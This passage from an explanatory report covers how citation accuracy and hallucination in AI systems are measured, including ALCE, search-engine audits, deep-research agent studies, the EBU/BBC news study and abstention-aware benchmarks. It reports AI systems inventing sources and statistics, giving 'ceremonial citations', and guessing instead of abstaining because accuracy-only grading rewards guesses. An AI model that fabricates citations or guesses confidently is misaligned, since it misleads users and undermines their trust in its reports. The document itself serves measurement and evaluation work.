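$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of citations, and *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number that fully support their statement. *T*<sub>ps</sub> counts citations that partly support their statement, but only where the citations together support the whole statement and none of them does so alone. Both citations in the amended example count, so precision is 100%. The citation in claim (b) scores zero because nothing cited supports the whole claim, even if a lenient rater decides that the contract partly supports "1.5% a year" because the number is right.

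Under this rule, precision can fall even when the reader loses nothing. If the system also cited a consolidated copy of the contract that contains both terms, that copy would support the sentence on its own, the other two citations would stop counting, and precision would drop from 100% to 33%.

### Scoring citations automatically

Human raters are slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that built RARR) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaces them with software. ALCE has 3,000 questions in three sets. Systems answer from 100-word passages and may cite up to three for each sentence. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters then checks whether the cited passages support the text.

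For recall, the software joins all the passages cited for a sentence and asks the model whether they support it. For precision, it looks for citations that contribute nothing. Let φ(*E*, *s*) be 1 if the model judges that evidence *E* supports sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. A citation *c* from the sentence's set of citations *C* is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

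A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that passage. A citation scores 1 if the sentence as a whole has support and the citation isn't irrelevant.

This avoids asking the model about partial support, which the model can't detect, but it can mark supporting citations as irrelevant. Suppose the amendment states the payment term, the contract and a renewal letter both state the notice period, and the system cites all three. Either the contract or the letter could be removed without losing support for the notice period, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant and precision is 33%. Liu and colleagues' rule would count all three. *ALiiCE* (2024) raises a related objection, that ALCE marks a citation as redundant when it supports one part of a sentence and another citation covers the whole.

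The details of a scoring rule can change a score more than a better model would. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-3.5 a citation precision of 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under the paper's own rule, while recall hardly differs (23.7% and 26.1%).

When people judged some of the same answers, their totals were close to those from ALCE's software. On ASQA, a set of questions with more than one valid answer, ChatGPT's recall was 74.7% according to people and 75.3% according to the software. The software was less reliable on individual judgments, agreeing with people on 85.1% of them for recall and 77.6% for precision, so its errors must have largely canceled out in the totals.

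The checker's errors stop canceling out when a system uses the score to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On ASQA, the automatic score rose by 8.6 percentage points but the human score by only 4.6. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. The answers improved, but the automatic score overstated the gain because choosing by score favors answers that the checker wrongly passes. A vendor that filters its outputs with a checker should therefore measure them with something else.

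A poor answer can also get high citation scores. A program that returned the top search result and cited it would score almost perfectly, so ALCE grades fluency and correctness too.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, how-to questions, debate topics, Reddit questions posted minutes earlier, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers recruited 34 people through Mechanical Turk and trained them to judge the answers. Most answers had one judge, but 250 had three, and any two of those three agreed at least 82% of the time.

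| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

People usually quote the average recall of about half, but YouChat, which rarely cited anything, lowers that average considerably. The other three engines averaged 65%. Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches that had a short factual answer and 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions, for which the engines seldom found a page with an answer. These products have changed a great deal since, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

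The more useful an engine's answers seemed, the less precise its citations were. The correlation is −0.96, but it comes from only the four averages in the table, which are too few to establish a general law, and usefulness varied by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The raters also scored usefulness before they saw any citations, so their scores don't reflect how easy an answer was to check.

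Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the precise engines copied from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two web pages about biological evolution, so its citations were correct but its answer didn't address the question. YouChat wrote a relevant answer with no citations. The researchers don't think the trade-off is inevitable. It is probably smaller for somebody who asks about a contract, because the relevant text is already in the document.

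### Working links and unsupported facts

By 2026, the systems that most needed checking were deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026 by a team at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models in this role. Onweller and colleagues drew 130 queries from two existing benchmarks and gave each model a web search tool and instructions on how to format its citations. Ordinary software then extracted every link and the sentences that went with it, and each pair faced three tests:

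- The link works, meaning that the page loads.
- The page is relevant, meaning that a language model acting as judge finds that it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- The page supports the facts, meaning that the judge finds the sentence's numbers, dates and assertions in it. Contradicted, missing and uncertain facts all fail.

| Developer | Queries that produced a cited report | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
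|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4 models) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Anthropic (5 models) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| Google (2 models) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest factual support, at 76.8%. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest of the leading models, at 38.9%, although 99.3% of its links worked. A reader who checked only whether its links worked would rarely have found a problem.

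In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported facts | Claude Opus 4.6, supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

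The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points. Onweller and colleagues report this as a 42% drop, but relative to the starting values, the drops are 79% and 28%. They attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read too many pages mixes up its sources.

### How far to trust those figures

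The judge may not have seen enough of each page. For the relevance test, it received the first 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words. The paper doesn't state the limit for the factual test, but its pseudocode passes the same page content to both. If the same limit applied, the judge would rate an annual report relevant from its opening but count a figure from page 30 as unsupported. That would produce the pattern in the results. It could also explain part of the fall with depth, if longer searches lead to longer documents.

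The software also assigns a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage. If a paragraph has four sentences and a single citation at the end that supports only the last sentence, the factual test scores it 25%. Liu and colleagues' method would give it a recall of 25% but a precision of 100%, because the only citation supports the sentence it is attached to. The rule is defensible, since models often do use one citation for a whole paragraph and readers understand it that way. But the score mixes recall and precision, and it penalizes models that cite once per paragraph more than models that cite every sentence. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how often they cite.

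Statements that combine sources also score poorly. The judge compares each sentence with one page at a time, so the amended contract sentence would fail twice, because each of its two citations supports only part of it. Reports based on 150 tool calls probably contain more such sentences than reports based on two.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they report no rate of agreement, so readers can't tell how often it was wrong or in which direction. The samples may also be smaller than they appear. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% match 25 and 29 queries out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives either rate. In the second experiment, the 78.6% for two tool calls could be 11 citations out of 14.

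Most of these problems would make support look lower than it was, although a lenient judge would make it look higher. The 39% to 77% range is therefore weak evidence of how often a careful reader would find that a citation doesn't support the text. Still, the gap between the share of links that work and the share of facts that are supported is too wide for these problems to explain all of it, particularly as Liu and colleagues' human raters had also found many citations to real pages that didn't support the text. The decline in support with depth is less certain. Support fell for both models, but most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two drops, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, which looks more like noise or a change in writing style than steady overload.

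### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

A deep research system usually consists of several agents, each a model with its own job. Searchers read web pages and extract or summarize their content, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact can lose its citation, or change, each time one agent passes it to another.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a method in August for finding where this happens. They compare each sentence an agent writes only with what that agent received, and sort its mistakes into four types:

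1. Hallucination: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
2. Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with material that had no citation.
3. Uncited output: the input had citations and the agent dropped them all.
4. Insufficient citations: the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

To trace an unsupported sentence in the final report, the method starts with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's input explains the sentence and its citations are correct, the method checks the agent that supplied that input, and keeps going back until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. It takes the page text from the system's log instead of downloading it again, which avoids failures from paywalls and changed pages.

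They applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators do. Agents that worked on one document at a time did well. For instance, 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent's page summaries had mistakes. The rate was 62.0% for AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a search together, and 70.8% for its researcher.

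AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were attributed to it. About 30% of those errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator's input contained the information but the citations were missing or incomplete, so someone could in principle fix these sentences by finding their sources. In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

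The orchestrator's share of the errors depends partly on the method. The search runs backward and stops at the first mistake, so when a researcher invents a claim without a citation and the orchestrator uses it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know where to catch errors, but it doesn't show where they began. The judge also makes mistakes, and its label matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences.

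Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions each. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the web pages. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (± 3.9) | 87.6% (± 3.0) | 52.6 |
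| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% (± 4.1) | 94.1% (± 2.0) | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% (± 3.2) | 91.0% (± 2.3) | 52.6 |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much a result would vary by chance. A five-point gain in recall is small next to standard errors of three to four, so either fix might have done little to improve recall. The gain in precision from using extracts is more convincing. Both fixes take little effort and neither seems to have made the reports worse, so a developer would lose little by trying them.

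### What journalists found in news answers

Journalists have also judged the sources that AI assistants give when people ask about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and a few hundred to local ones.

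The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. A significant sourcing problem could be a source that didn't support the claim, a false or uncheckable statement about where information came from, or a missing source.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
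|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been 18%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited a broadcaster by name (for example, "according to CBC News") but linked to a different organization or to nothing. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini followed the request only in the wording of its answers. People who ask about the news without such a request might see this less often.

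These percentages are shares of answers, so they can't be compared with citation recall or precision. A long answer with one bad citation counts the same as an answer with no working citations. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results because they want AI companies to be regulated and to give broadcasters more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names reduces bias in the comparison between products more than in the overall percentages. Still, journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresents their own newsroom's work.

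The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier, and the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions. The 2025 results seem to be the latest. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July.

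### Invented references and real ones that don't fit

A citation that scores zero for precision may lead to something that doesn't exist or to a real source that doesn't contain the claim. In the contract summary, a citation to clause 40 of a 12-clause contract would lead to something that doesn't exist. The citation on claim (b) leads to a real clause that doesn't contain the claim.

The broadcasters found both invented sources and real sources that didn't support the text. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced credible-looking links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a polarizing topic would think it had quietly removed an article. Perplexity cited a real report by Germany's *Tagesschau* for the statement that the program had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian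 and illiberal, but the report contained no such description. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called references like this "ceremonial citations".

Software can find most invented references by looking them up, though a dead link is ambiguous, because the page may have existed when the system read it. A log of the pages the system retrieved resolves this, and Hirsch and colleagues used theirs to discard any link that the system had never opened. Structured citations largely prevent the problem. Neither helps with a real source that lacks the claim, which somebody or some checker has to read. (HALLUHARD also scores the two kinds of failure separately.)

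A combined score doesn't separate invented citations from real ones that fail to support the text. Suppose that 5 of a system's 100 citations are invented and another 19 lead to real documents that don't support the claim. Its citation precision is 76%, but its vendor could truthfully advertise that 95% of its citations are real.

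## Measuring errors when the model answers from memory

People often ask an AI system a question without supplying a document. If the model also doesn't search the web, it must answer from memory. Such answers have no source or citation to check, so tests can measure only their factual accuracy. Researchers usually ask questions with short, settled answers and compare each reply with an answer key.

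A model that doesn't know the answer can say so or make something up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would give the same score if the model had said three times that it didn't know. Tests of answers from memory therefore have to count abstentions separately from errors.

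SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests models on 4,326 factual questions and grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, in the first results, models that reason at length before replying abstained more often than the others. OpenAI suggested that these models may use the extra reasoning to detect when they lack the answer.

By September 2025 some models were scoring nearly 100% on SimpleQA, according to Kalai and colleagues. Web search probably explains much of this, since four leading models with default settings answered only 37% to 71% of the questions correctly in February 2026. SimpleQA doesn't measure memory when a model can look up the answers.

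### Errors from facts seen rarely

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace some errors to facts that appear rarely in the training data. They begin by turning a language model into a classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above some cutoff, the classifier calls the statement valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that, roughly,

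$$\text{error rate of generated text} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{misclassification rate}$$

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements make up half of the classifier's test. Birthdays show why the two rates are connected. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can't tell the correct date from the 364 wrong ones. If it still names a date about as often as people do in ordinary text, that date will nearly always be wrong.

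A method devised by Alan Turing can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, based on the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

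The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *s* is the share of training facts that appear once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. δ is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities differ from the true frequencies. With *s* at 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples it is under 8%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections of facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this argument that did not include questions or abstentions.

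The result applies to models before post-training. Pre-training tends to make δ small, but developers can then teach a model to abstain, which makes δ larger and allows the error rate to fall below the limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions only from a stored list or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can avoid errors by abstaining, but a program this limited would not be much use to most customers.

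The rarity of a fact in the training data doesn't explain every error. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most references should appear in the data several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most tests give them no credit for it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can only help. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, while a "fair"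 answer with hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy can favor the one that guesses more. The GPT-5 system card, a report OpenAI published with the model in 2025, gives SimpleQA results for two small models. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

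How large the difference in errors looks depends on the denominator. These percentages follow from OpenAI's figures:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 33% | 99% |

Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison themselves. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. These figures differ noticeably from OpenAI's published result, so a laboratory's figure may not carry over to another setup. When they told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini had been ahead on correct answers only because it guessed more often.

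Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy scores help hallucinations persist, because developers choose models and training methods partly by those scores. This is plausible, but their evidence concerns the incentive and doesn't show how much developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower in accuracy than its predecessor.

### When an answer is worth the risk

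A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*.

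With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. At exactly 75%, the expected gain is zero. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2 by mistake, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

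The three-point penalty for wrong answers can change which strategy scores higher. Suppose a model is asked 60 questions that it is 95% likely to get right and 40 that it is 50% likely to get right. If it answers all of them, it would get about 77 right and 23 wrong, for a score of 77 − 3 × 23 = 8. If it answers only the 60 easier questions, it would get about 57 right and 3 wrong, for a score of 57 − 3 × 3 = 48. Measured by plain accuracy, the first strategy scores higher, 77% to 57%.

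Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the model can respond accordingly. They also propose using such scoring in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination.

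They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, to see whether a scoring rule would reward a developer for adding a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table shows the results before and after adding the safeguard, when the question doesn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the two published scores.

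| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score when an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if judging by accuracy alone, but would adopt it for all four if deducting a point for each error. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. The technique was slightly different at zero, however, because the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

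Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. They abstained more when the penalty was larger, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, lower than they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to the threshold rule

One reason for those negative scores may be that a model can't follow the rule well unless it can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models with an equivalent rule, points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but not the ability to make that estimate. There is some evidence that models can make useful estimates. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, closely tracked its error rate. Without any stated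 threshold, Gemma became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%, a much lower threshold than most businesses would want.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. It is less clear whether one model can learn to follow every confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a model on many thresholds, and reports other researchers' view that no single model has the capacity to suit every attitude to risk. Kalai and colleagues think a single model could be best at all thresholds if each question states which one applies. A company with one product and one kind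 of user can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. But a company can set one in the system's standing instructions, based on its own costs. If a correct answer from a support chatbot saves $10 and a wrong one costs $30 to fix, an error costs three times what a correct answer saves, so the threshold should be 75%.

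Like an overall error rate, the rule treats all errors as equally bad. The company could set a higher threshold for questions about money, but somebody would have to decide which questions those are. The rule also covers only answers and abstentions, whereas a person might say "sometime in the autumn" or ask what the question means.

Giving the model a search engine reduces the number of questions it has to answer from memory, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. (A similar problem arises when a user supplies a document that doesn't contain the answer.)

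### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a test from a company that compares AI models, deducts a point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which covers 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models get no documents or web access.

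An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and people review them. Each question must be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and must have one short, exact answer that doesn't depend on having read a particular page. The agent rewrites or drops questions that fail these requirements. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the Bingham Canyon copper mine's output as too ambiguous to fix.

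Under the instructions, each model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and a reply of 28.0 is incorrect.

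If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the two main scores are

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. This scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, because an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports such a score, according to Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

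The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected some others and added new ones. It has again published some of the questions. When v1.1 came out in October 2026, the 86 models tested had almost the same net scores on the public questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that developers had not trained on the public questions, but they could still do so later.

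### Reading the December 2026 results

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 57% (12 divided by 21). These figures are calculated from rounded scores, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

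Fable 5.2 was right about six and a half times as often as it was wrong, so the 57% doesn't mean that most of its answers were invented. The 12% isn't a general error rate either, because the test's questions were chosen to be difficult for leading models.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B came third at 8%, though it is a tiny model that probably can't answer many questions about contract law or heating values. Such a model can get a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical weak model on 100 questions.

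| | Claude Fable 5.2 (calculated) | Invented weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 9 | 90 |
| Net score | 67 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 50% |

The weak model is wrong half the time when it answers, yet its hallucination rate is less than a tenth of Fable 5.2's. The net score has a milder version of this problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

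A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the nine questions in the table that it got neither right nor wrong, it would have 88 correct answers and the same 12 wrong ones. Its rate would rise from 57% (12 of the 21 replies that weren't correct) to 100% (12 of 12).

This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the hallucination rate subtracted from 100% has a weight of 5%. On the figures above, Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate, a total of 10.04 before rounding. If it correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, it would earn 8.0 and 2.0, a total of 10.00. The index discourages wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but here it also slightly penalizes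 a correct answer. Using the net score would avoid this.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is still informative, even without its accuracy. Since the rate is a share of the replies that weren't correct, its wrong answers can't make up more than about 4% of all questions, compared with Fable 5.2's 12%. The difference matters most when errors are expensive. If an error cost nine points instead of one, Fable 5.2's replies would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than no answers at all. (It might abstain more if the instructions stated that penalty.)

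These results are far better than those of a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8, and the best accuracy was 39%. The original and v1.1 have different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But most models score lower on v1.1, so the new questions can't account for a rise from 4.8 to 67.

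### Detecting errors without a source

Tests like these need an answer key, which a company doesn't have for its customers' questions. It can instead ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains the reasoning behind such methods: a model that lacks the knowledge to answer will often produce arbitrary answers that contradict each other. Kalai's three birthdays are an example.

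The answers have to agree in meaning, since "1987" and "The company was founded in 1987" are different strings of text but the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, by checking whether each one implies the other.
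3. Software computes how spread out the answers are across the groups.

In its simplest form, with *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the measure is

$$\text{Semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six give one year, three give another and one gives a third, it is 0.90. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. The company then chooses a cutoff, ideally by testing the method on questions with known answers, and has the system abstain or call a person when the entropy exceeds the cutoff.

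The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1. The entropy of these answers was at most 0.69, less than in the example of the three years. If the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero. Misconceptions that appear often in the training data can also produce low entropy, because the model has learned them as firmly as true facts.

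The two-answer safeguard gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the safeguard, and about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Some may have remained because the model wrongly judged two different answers to be consistent, and more samples would catch some of the others. The safeguard also removed correct answers on 3% to 13% of all questions, and it needs three calls to the model instead of one.

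Asking the model how confident it is takes fewer resources, but calibration error, the usual score for its answers, can mislead. This score compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero. If a model is consistent and confident about something false, someone has to look up the answer to find the error.

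## Measured error rates on business documents

In most business uses, somebody gives the model a contract, a report or a set of policies and expects an answer that keeps to them. The model doesn't have to answer from memory, and a tester can compare its output with the documents supplied. The tests below therefore mostly measure faithfulness to those documents. Their error rates range from about 1% to over 80%, partly because some models are much better than others and partly because the testers counted different things.

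### Vectara's summary leaderboard

The most quoted figures come from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Since 2023 it has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain information that the original doesn't support. In late 2025 it replaced the test because the best models were scoring almost the same. Vectara says the new version has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology, and that the longest have 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. The company keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the test.

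Each model receives one article at a time, with instructions to write a concise, factual summary using only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. The summary must keep the article's tone and be no more than 20% of its length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying it can't write a summary.

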